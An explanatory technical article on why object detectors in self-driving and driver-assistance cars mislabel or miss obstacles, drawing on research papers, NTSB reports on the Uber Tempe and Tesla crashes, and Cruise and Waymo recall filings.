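An object can be on a detector's list of labels and still look unlike its training images. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested this with 3D computer models of 20 vehicles and 10 other things found in traffic, such as a traffic light. They mainly used Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that gives a whole image one of 1,000 labels and does not draw boxes. It correctly labeled 83% of the computer-generated pictures in ordinary views and 77% of real photographs, so the artificial look was not a serious problem.

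Alcorn and colleagues then moved and rotated the objects at random. For the median object, the classifier was correct in only 3.09% of the pictures, and brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference. In some cases, turning a correctly labeled object by about ten degrees, or tipping it by about eight, was enough to make the classifier mislabel it.

The object detector YOLOv3, which was trained on a different image collection, also failed on 75.5% of the misclassified pictures.

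Random rotation produces many views that a driver never meets, such as a bus seen from directly below, so accuracy in traffic should be far higher than 3%. Some of the errors would also be harmless on the road. Mistaking a cab for a school bus, for example, matters little because a car should avoid hitting either. However, some of the strange poses do occur on roads, like a truck on its side across a lane, and they tend to occur when braking matters most. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the trailer at Williston may also have been seen from an unusual angle.

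Alcorn and colleagues tried adding pictures of their 30 objects in difficult poses to the training data, but the resulting network still did not generalize well to other objects of the same kinds. It may have learned to recognize particular buses upside down, for example, but not upside-down buses in general. Thirty objects make a small training set, so this result doesn't show that a much larger one would fail.

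### Objects in unexpected surroundings

A detector's output for an object also depends on the object's surroundings. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of some photographs and pasted them into others. In a picture of a living room, they placed an elephant in different positions. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN trained to label elephants, missed it in many positions and labeled it a chair in one. With the elephant in some positions, the detector also stopped reporting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, or changed the label of a chair to "couch".

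To measure how common this is, Rosenfeld and colleagues slid pasted objects across 29 images in five-pixel steps. At each position, they compared the boxes for the original objects with the boxes from before the pasted object was added. With a loose requirement of 0.5 average overlap, the detections of the original objects changed at 20.6% of positions, often because the pasted object covered something. But the pasted object also changed detections of things it did not touch. When the researchers excluded positions where it covered any of the original detections, the figure was still 4.5%.

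One of their examples helps to explain how this happens. YOLOv3 labeled a partly hidden cat as a zebra, and they changed the picture in steps:

| Change to the picture | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Zebra |
| Blank out everything outside the box | Zebra |
| Also blank out everything inside the box except the cat | Cat |
| Instead, fill the area outside the box with random noise | Dog |

The box around a cat is rectangular, so it also contains some of the cat's surroundings, and the detector uses these as evidence for the label. The network also combines information over wide areas of the image, so noise outside the box could change the label to "dog". A pedestrian half hidden by a parked bicycle is difficult to label for the same reason, because the bicycle fills much of the box.

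An object's surroundings often help a detector label it. A small dark shape on a pavement is more likely to be a pedestrian than the same shape on a roof. A detector that has learned this will do better on ordinary streets but worse when an object is out of place, such as a mattress on a motorway.

Pasting creates sharp edges that real photographs do not have, and these may have caused some of the changes. The test was also small, and the effect might be less common in real scenes, so the numbers are best taken only as proof that it exists.

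### High confidence in a wrong label

Later steps could discount wrong labels if their confidence scores were always low. To check calibration, or how well scores match accuracy, engineers group detections with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that were correct.

A detector can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for unfamiliar objects. Suppose it gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 objects. Of these, 990 are familiar, and 891 of their labels are correct. The other ten are outside the closed set, so all ten labels are wrong. Overall, 89.1% of the labels are correct, close to the 90% that a score of 0.9 implies. If test images include few unknown objects, their wrong labels will barely affect the standard calibration check.

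Confidence need not fall as an object becomes stranger, because of how many neural networks compute their scores. These networks consist of units whose output is zero below some level and rises in a straight line above it. A network of such units is piecewise linear, so if the input keeps moving in one direction, each raw score eventually follows a straight line. If the lines have different slopes, the gap between the top score and the others eventually keeps growing, and softmax converts a larger gap into higher confidence.

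For example, suppose a network has only two labels. Far from its training data, the raw score for "vehicle" rises by 0.5 for each unit of distance and the score for "pedestrian" rises by 0.3, starting from the same value. After one unit, the gap is 0.2 and softmax gives "vehicle" a value of 0.55. After ten units, the gap is 2 and the value is 0.88. After 50 units, the gap is 10 and the value is 0.99995. The network's confidence therefore approaches 1 as the input moves further from the training data. If there were also a background label and its score rose fastest, the network would report with almost full confidence that no object was there.

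Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image can only move a limited distance away. The argument shows that nothing in such a network forces confidence to fall, but it doesn't establish how often confidence stays high. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, the classifier was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a typical top score of 0.21, compared with 0.41 when it was right. A confidence threshold would therefore have removed many errors, but not all. Across the 30 objects, the classifier gave 797 different wrong labels with a score of at least 0.7.

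The overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards, could have served as a warning. Joseph and colleagues built a detector, ORE, that uses a quantity called energy to recover it:

energy = −T × log(sum of e^(score / T) over the object labels)

Engineers choose the value of T. With T equal to 1 and the dumpster's original scores of 1.8 for vehicle and 0.5 for pedestrian, the energy is −2.04. Subtracting 7 from both scores raises the energy to 4.96 but leaves the softmax values unchanged. High energy suggests an unknown object, and ORE uses examples to estimate which energies indicate known objects and which indicate unknown ones. During training, ORE also labels regions "unknown" if they look like objects but have no human-drawn box, so it does not learn to treat all of them as background.

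Li and colleagues tested ORE on CODA and measured an average recall of 8.3%, against 6.8% for a Faster R-CNN trained on the same images. ORE's average recall was only 3.4% for objects outside the common categories, which it was supposed to report as unknown. Energy can improve the decision about a box only if the detector has already proposed that box.

### Flashing lights

A detector's scores can also fail for an ordinary car in full view. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated how emergency lights affect these scores, following 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted a white Honda Civic with flashing red and blue lights and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, turning the lights on halfway through. They then ran four public detectors on every frame.

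The scores for "car" stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, dropping below 0.4 in some frames for three of the detectors (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD). SSD's score for the car was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one with them on. Footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone showed the same general pattern.

The cause appears to be the light itself, which scatters in the lens and changes the car's colours in the image. Using one set of blue lights, Feldman and colleagues found that the scores of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times per second. A light sensor pointed at the lights measured the same frequency.

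The size of the effect depended on the colour of the lights and how dark it was. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN still gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames, but with red and blue lights, about 20% of its scores were below 0.4. In a test with a smartphone five metres from a car with flashing lights, its lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark.

Brief drops in the score matter if a car waits for steady evidence before it brakes. At 1.3 flashes per second, one cycle lasts 0.77 seconds. If the score is below the threshold for 0.3 seconds of each cycle, the longest unbroken detection lasts 0.47 seconds. Software that requires half a second would never confirm the other car, even though the detector reports it most of the time. The three public trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried, which are meant to bridge such gaps, did not make up for the lost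 detections.

These experiments do not show what caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector; they used only the cameras of the commercial systems and ran public software on the recordings. They stated that the real causes might differ. NHTSA told them that some driver-assistance systems had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances, which supports the general concern but not this particular mechanism.

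Engineers know about this problem in advance, so they can reduce it through training. Feldman and colleagues combined a detector with a filter that removes the glare and a second copy of the detector trained on images with artificial emergency lights. In tests on videos of real emergency vehicles, this raised the average score for cars by 0.20 and the lowest score by 0.33, for both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

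### Deliberate deception

An attacker can look for the conditions in which a detector performs worst instead of leaving them to chance. Feldman and colleagues point out that someone could use emergency lights to make cars miss an obstacle, targeting either any passing car or a particular one. When they reported their findings to Tesla, the company replied that adversarial changes to the environment fell outside its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

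An attacker usually can't experiment on the detector inside the car, and has to hope that an image that fools a public detector will also fool the car's. Errors carry over between systems, but less well when the systems differ more. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, at least 99% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other classifiers trained on the same images, while 75.5% fooled YOLOv3. A car differs further because it has its own camera, movement, tracking and perhaps radar. A successful attack on a public detector is therefore a reason to test the car, but weak evidence that the car would fail.

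### Newer and larger models

Better networks have reduced some of these errors more than others. The CODA results from 2022 were an early sign of this. Li and colleagues tested Cascade R-CNN with an older image-processing network, ResNet-50, and a newer one, Swin-Tiny. Average precision, in the third column, is a standard overall score that also penalizes false detections.

| Training images | Network | Average precision on ordinary images | CODA recall, common categories | CODA recall, all objects |
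|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA10M | ResNet-50 | 39.4% | 27.2% | 8.3% |
| SODA10M | Swin-Tiny | 41.1% | 30.4% | 8.2% |
| BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 32.4% | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| BDD100K | Swin-Tiny | 34.5% | 31.0% | 9.9% |
| Waymo | ResNet-50 | 42.6% | 18.9% | 6.6% |
| Waymo | Swin-Tiny | 44.2% | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The newer network did better on ordinary images and on unusual examples of common categories, such as an oddly shaped truck. It did slightly worse on CODA as a whole, where most objects are outside those categories. The account of background learning predicts this, because a network that learns its training images more thoroughly also gets better at ignoring the unlabeled objects in them.

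Li and colleagues found that detectors trained on BDD100K generally detected more of the CODA objects than those trained on the other two collections. They attributed this to BDD100K's larger set of labels, although the collections also differ in other ways. They added that nobody could label every kind of object that appears on roads.

Later detectors have not closed the gap. In Montoya and colleagues' 2025 tests, RT-DETR had an average precision of 70.4% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 48.7% for Faster R-CNN. On the driving images, their scores were much closer, at 33.3% and 31.2%. On average, the detectors tested still failed to report most unknown objects, but the summary combines their results, so it does not show whether the stronger ones missed fewer.

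Open-vocabulary detectors replace the closed set of labels with a list that the user writes. They learn from images paired with text, so an engineer can add "dumpster" to the list without retraining the detector. This makes the list much easier to extend, but somebody still has to think of the word before the car meets the object, unless a general word such as "obstacle" works well enough.

Open-vocabulary detectors can still miss objects. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add objects to real street pictures and tested several of these detectors on them. The detectors missed some of the added objects, and their performance depended more on an object's position than on its identity. If position matters more, a longer list of words will not fix those misses. Generated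 objects may differ from real ones in ways that affect a detector, so road tests with real objects would be more convincing.

The *OV3D-Bench* benchmark (August 2026) compares seven open-vocabulary detectors that estimate an object's position in three dimensions from a single camera. Their main source of error was matching objects to words, not geometry. This doesn't contradict Mütze and colleagues, who studied whether detectors overlook objects added to a scene, but it does suggest that these detectors can often locate an object better than they can name it. A driving system benefits from that only if it keeps the position when the name is doubtful. If the detector reports only objects that match one of the supplied words well, it can discard a well-placed box because the match is poor.

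Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, might recognize a much wider range of objects. But Montoya and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no method that used such models to flag unknown objects among a detector's outputs, and they proposed testing the models in future work. Glare and darkness remain a problem even for a model that can name almost anything, because it needs a usable image.

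## How a wrong label affects tracking, prediction and planning

Sensors may still track an object well when its label is wrong or keeps changing. In the Tempe crash, Uber's test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, when she was about 107 metres ahead. Stopping within that distance would have required decelerating at about 1.8 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the 7 that Uber allowed its software to use. The system tracked her until impact, but its predictions of her path depended on a label that kept changing, so it did not brake for her until 0.2 seconds before impact at the earliest.

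NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling north at about 45 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes. The road was dry and had street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, from the car's left to its right, at a place with no crosswalk.

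### The labels, second by second

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left through lane |
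| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The radar detected her first, classified her as a vehicle, and estimated her speed. But she had very little speed along the radar's beam because she was crossing it at nearly a right angle.

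At 5.2 seconds, the lidar detected an unknown object. The software treated the object as new, so it had no earlier positions from which to calculate a speed, and it predicted that the object would stay where it was. A second later the label changed to vehicle, and the software again had no history to use. This label lasted long enough for the software to predict some movement by 3.9 seconds. Using its usual goal for vehicles, it predicted that she would travel north in the lane next to the car's, when she was walking across that lane.

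Over the next 1.1 seconds, the label switched several times between vehicle and other. Each switch reset the prediction to "stationary", and whenever the vehicle label persisted, the prediction went back to travel along the left lane. When the label changed to bicycle at 2.6 seconds, the software again predicted no movement at first, then movement along the left lane a tenth of a second later. None of these predictions put her in front of the car.

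At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software labeled her "other" again. It planned to steer around her on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible. The software now labeled her a bicycle travelling along the car's lane and detected an emergency.

The speeds fall near the bottom of the table because the car was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, not because it was responding to the pedestrian. The software had begun planning the turn 3.6 seconds before the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

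### The rules behind the predictions

Three of Uber's design rules made the changing labels dangerous. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that anything labeled "other" would stay where it was. And it assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, so the design did not account for someone crossing in the middle of a block.

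The crosswalk rule affected this crash less directly, because the software never labeled her a pedestrian. NTSB noted that if the software had labeled her one consistently, it might have predicted her path from her observed speed despite the rule. A correct label that kept dropping out would have been much less useful, because the software would have discarded her observed speed each time.

NTSB also wrote that because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. That would mean her location affected the label, but the rule NTSB described concerns goals, which the software assigned after the label. The report doesn't explain how location could have affected the label, and a person walking beside a bicycle would be hard to label anywhere.

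People crossing mid-block were a familiar hazard. Uber trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such crossings. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### What the position history would have shown

The pedestrian's walking speed can be estimated from her positions without any label. At the crash site, the left through lane began 6.0 metres from the median kerb, going by the road and lane widths that NTSB measured. At 5.6 seconds she was about 3.0 metres from the kerb, and at 3.9 seconds she had just entered that lane:

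crossing speed = (6.0 − 3.0) / (5.6 − 3.9) = 3.0 / 1.7 ≈ 1.8 metres per second

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and would cover that distance in 3.7 seconds at its current speed. In that time, the pedestrian would walk another 6.7 metres, which would put her 12.7 metres from the kerb, about 0.4 metres past the middle of the car's lane and directly in front of it. To stop within the 74 metres, the car needed to decelerate at only about 2.7 metres per second squared.

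Her later position fits this estimate. The car's lane began 10.2 metres from the kerb, and according to NTSB's data, she was partly in it at 1.5 seconds. She would have walked 4.2 metres in 2.4 seconds, which is again about 1.8 metres per second.

The next table assumes she kept to this speed. The third column shows how much sideways movement the software stopped using each time the label changed, and the fourth shows how far she still had to walk before the impact.

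| Seconds before impact | New label | Movement since first detection | Movement still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | 0.7 m | 9.4 m |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | 2.5 m | 7.6 m |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | 5.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 1.5 | Other | 7.4 m | 2.7 m |

In all four rows, the software predicted that she would stand still, so the last column is also the error in its prediction. At 2.6 seconds, for example, it placed her 4.7 metres to the left of where the car would hit her, more than the width of a lane. By then she had walked 5.4 metres across the road.

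A reset also makes the next speed estimate less reliable. If each measured position can be wrong by 10 centimetres, two errors in opposite directions add up to 20 centimetres. That changes the estimated speed by at most 0.12 metres per second over 1.7 seconds, but by up to 2 metres per second over a tenth of a second, which is more than her walking speed. At 2.5 seconds the bicycle label was only a tenth of a second old, so its history was hardly enough to distinguish a walking person from a stationary one. The prediction then had to come almost entirely from the goal attached to the label.

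Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 seconds, the software had labelled her a vehicle for 0.3 seconds. She had moved about half a metre sideways in that time, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane. Either its measurements were too rough to show the movement or it gave the goal more weight than the movement. A longer history fixes the measurement problem, but it doesn't help if the software assumes that vehicles never move sideways.

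The NTSB did not report why Uber discarded the history. One possible reason is that a change of label sometimes means the tracker has jumped to another object. For example, the tracker might add a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van to the van's track. The two positions might be two metres apart in a tenth of a second, implying an implausible speed of 20 metres per second. But position is a better test for such a jump than the label. The woman in Tempe moved about 18 centimetres every tenth of a second, which looks like one object moving smoothly, regardless of its label.

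### The second without braking

When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it began the one-second braking delay that Uber had added to limit false alarms. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than the cap of 7 metres per second squared, or jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

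The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. Avoiding the collision still required more braking than the limits allowed, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The data do not show whether the car started to slow before the operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Because of the limit on jerk, the software had to recognize the danger much earlier than a driver would. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum of 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then needs about 42 metres to stop, so the software had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. At that moment, the software was predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

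By 1.2 seconds before impact, removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Under the same braking limits, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph, based on the speeds in NTSB's table. Uber later raised the limit on jerk to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These rough estimates suggest that the gradual build-up of braking added more to the impact speed than the delay did.

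### The operator and the Volvo's own brakes

Uber relied on the operator to catch errors like these. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console about 6 seconds before the impact and did not look back at the road until about 1 second before it. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet recorded no interaction.

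The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate oversight of operators as a contributing factor. The company had recorded drivers with an inward-facing camera but rarely checked the footage, and in autumn 2017 it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

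The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It began braking only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, but slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the simulation probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, got a broadly similar result on a closed track, where a standard XC90 either avoided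 a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Uber's revised software

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with software that kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The software could also give a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber removed the braking delay and let the software brake to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't avoid. The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command took priority.

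Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. The company reported that the new version detected the woman and correctly labeled her a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The software predicted that she would cross in front of the car and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent it.

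This is Uber's claim about its own simulation, and the NTSB did not report an independent test. Uber also knew how the crash had happened when it revised the software, so one success on the same data is weak evidence of how it would handle other crossings. More importantly, the new version labeled her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show whether keeping the position history would have saved her if the label had still been wrong. A better test would have fed the new software the old sequence of labels and checked whether it still braked.

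### A bus with a hidden front half

Cases from driverless fleets show that later steps can fail even when the label is right. The best public accounts of three such cases are the companies' own recall filings to NHTSA, which describe safety defects and their remedies. The companies released little of the underlying data.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The bus had pulled out of a stop in front of the car and then slowed. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections of the bus at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. The software then predicted that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

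In its post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, Cruise reported that the collision happened at about 10 mph, that no one was injured, and that the car had recognized that the bus could bend. As far as this account shows, the category was correct, and the fault lay in what the software inferred from it. The rear half of an articulated bus usually follows the front half. But the car could no longer detect the front half, and the software gave its guess about that half more weight than the observed movement of the rear half, which was directly ahead.

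A less specific label might have been safer here. If the software had treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle, it would not have based its prediction on the hidden front half and could have responded when the rear slowed. Cruise traced the error to a software release of 12 January 2023 and updated all 300 affected systems within two days of the crash. The company reported no other collisions from this cause in more than a million driverless miles.

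### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, two cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, hit the same pickup truck within a few minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards along the centre turn lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how the pickup's rearmost axle was steered well to one side, which made the pickup stick out into the next lane instead of following directly behind the tow truck. The front left corner of a Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

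Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. Waymo did not disclose what path the software predicted for the pickup or how it labeled the pickup, and there is no evidence that the label was wrong.

A vehicle's orientation is usually a good guide to its path because wheels roll forwards much more easily than they slide sideways. But suppose a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second points 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Software that expects it to go where it points would predict that after two seconds it will be 6.8 metres to the side and out of the lane, when it will still be in the lane. The prediction for the pickup could have failed in this way, or because the software expected it to swing back into line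 behind the tow truck, as a normal trailer would.

Either way, the pickup's earlier positions would have contradicted the prediction, because the truck kept the same angle and the same place in the lane as it moved. The two collisions also show how errors repeat across a fleet. A human driver behind the first car might have learned from the collision, but the second car was running the same software. Waymo's recall covered 444 systems, and the company updated them all between 20 December and 12 January.

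### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, again in Phoenix, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 systems, lists four conditions for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the driveable surface
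- the perception software gave the pole a low damage score
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear

Waymo did not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how bad it would be to hit the object. A planner needs some such estimate, or it would brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a concrete block. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for giving up the manoeuvre and the damage score for hitting an object. With a damage score of 100, even a 5% chance of hitting the pole carries an expected penalty of 5 points, so the planner gives up the manoeuvre. With a score of 0.5, the expected penalty for continuing is never more than 0.5 points, so the planner would drive into the pole even if the detector were certain it was there.

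A safety blog's article, *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), states that the software correctly classified the object as a utility pole. It suggests that someone had marked the whole category as acceptable to hit. If so, the error was in a value attached to the correct label, and it applied to every utility pole. But the article presents this explanation partly as speculation, and Waymo reported neither the pole's label nor whether the score came from its category. The software could also have calculated a score for this pole from its appearance. The filing does establish that the perception software registered the object and underrated the harm of hitting it.

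According to the article, the map was also correct, since the alley was driveable apart from its poles, and the map update was only a workaround. But Waymo wrote in its filing that the mapping updates would ensure that the map met its specifications by including a hard edge near poles, which implies that the map had not met them before. A hard edge would have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the pole's damage score.

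That may help explain why testing missed the error. Most poles stand behind a kerb or near other things a car avoids, so a car could pass thousands of them without the low score affecting its path. The error came to light only when a car manoeuvred towards the edge of an alley where a pole stood on the driveable surface.

### Later recalls

Newer filings often leave the source of the error unclear. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven of these collisions, and Waymo reported nine more, none of which caused injuries. The company attributed the collisions to how its software detected the objects or how it responded to the detections. The filing doesn't show whether the software missed the barriers or treated them as harmless.

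Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a clearer case of a prediction problem. At speeds above 40 mph, Zoox's driverless car could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of how a vehicle approaching from a driveway at a right angle would behave. The risk was greatest with vehicles that crept forward but eventually stopped. Recognizing an object as a vehicle doesn't show whether its driver will pull out.

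In July 2026, Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which could occur together. The software might fail to recognize the zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which better recognition would not fix.

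## Documented misidentification in driver-assistance cars on sale

Uber's test car in Tempe logged the labels its software gave the pedestrian. Cars on sale rarely keep such a detailed record, and often only the manufacturer can read it. No published log from the crashes below shows that the software mislabeled an object. In the better-documented failures, the software either missed an object or detected it and dismissed it, and in several cases the public evidence is too limited to tell which.

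### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence of misidentification is a logged classification, which is the car's record of what its software reported at the time. A manufacturer's account is weaker. The company can read data that nobody else can, but it may be facing a lawsuit or a recall, and it often explains how the system works in general rather than what it did in a particular crash. The weakest evidence is inference from video or the dashboard display. A roadside video can show that a car didn't brake, but it can't show why the car didn't brake.

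It is easy to infer too much from a dashboard display, which shows icons for objects the car has supposedly detected. If the moon appeared as a yellow traffic light, some part of the software would probably have mislabeled it. But the display may use a different threshold from the braking software, so the car could show a traffic light without responding to it.

Evidence about a single crash can vary in reliability. For example, a log may establish when the car detected an obstacle, while the only explanation for the delay comes from the manufacturer.

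### The Culver City fire truck

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck that was parked diagonally across a carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with its emergency lights flashing. The Tesla had been following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the vehicle in front moved right three to four seconds before the crash. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerated towards the 80 mph its driver had set and hit the fire truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt.

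The log shows that the system detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and warned the driver but did not brake. Three seconds before impact, the car was about 35 metres from the truck, and from 21 mph it could have stopped in that distance by braking at only 1.3 metres per second squared. By the time the system detected the object, the car was about 7 metres away and would have had to brake at about 14 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is more than tyres can provide.

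The log therefore shows the late detection but not the reason for it. Tesla told NTSB that the emergency braking required the radar and the camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the classification of a vehicle as a threat. This is a general account from the manufacturer, and investigators could not check it against the camera data, which were unavailable.

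Until the last half second, the log is consistent with a missed detection, although a filter could have been discarding the truck's radar echo. In the last half second, the system had registered an object but didn't brake. One sensor may have detected the object without confirmation from the other, but by then braking could have done little.

The main explanation for Williston, that the system was not designed for crossing traffic, doesn't apply to a vehicle stopped ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018), which covered the Culver City crash, cited NHTSA's finding that a Tesla had avoided crashes in most of its rear-end tests. But the fire truck in Culver City was at an angle, and another vehicle had blocked it from view. Engineers call this a cut-out scenario. It is difficult because the software has only a few seconds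 to detect the obstacle and start tracking it.

The flashing lights could also have affected the camera, but no evidence connects them to the failure. Feldman and colleagues found a much weaker effect in daylight, and this crash happened at 8:40 a.m.

### The Mountain View crash barrier

Two months later, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash attenuator, a barrier that crumples to protect cars from the end of a concrete wall. The driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* reports on this crash.

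According to the NTSB, the car began steering left into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit lane 5.9 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 375 feet (114 metres) from the barrier and no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph. It could still have stopped at that point by braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, but the collision warning did not sound and the automatic braking did not activate. The car hit the barrier at nearly 71 mph.

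The car made two separate errors. It left its lane, probably because the lines bordering the triangle resembled lane markings, and it did not respond to the barrier. The log shows both errors, but the published data do not show whether any sensor registered the barrier. The software may have failed to detect it, or may have classified it as roadside equipment and ignored it.

The NTSB noted that the warning and braking systems were designed and tested to recognize vehicles. A crash barrier was not among the objects they were designed to recognize. As in the Williston crash, knowing how the systems were designed is not enough to determine which step failed.

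After the crash, Tesla added a warning and braking feature called "Drivable Space". The name suggests that the feature checks whether the road ahead is clear, which would not require the car to recognize a barrier.

The NTSB also recommended expanding the collision-avoidance tests in the government's consumer rating program to cover common obstacles, including roadside safety hardware and vehicles seen from the side. NHTSA (2020) responded to the recommendation in a letter.

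### Crashes known mainly from video

On 1 June 2020, traffic cameras in Taiwan filmed a Tesla Model 3 driving into the roof of a truck that lay on its side across a freeway. The driver reportedly told police that the driver-assistance system was on. The video is good evidence that the car did not stop for a large obstacle in daylight. An overturned truck also presents the kind of unfamiliar view that made classifiers fail in Alcorn and colleagues' tests. Without the car's log, nobody can tell from the footage whether the system missed the truck, mislabeled it or dismissed it.

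NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it counted 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla had hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. But the agency was mainly investigating whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive, and Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 had added more driver alerts. The 211 crashes are not a count of misidentified objects, and some may have involved obstacles that the software detected too late or was never designed to brake for.

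### Ford's BlueCruise crashes

The most informative log from a car on sale comes from a Ford. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night while using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers both crashes.

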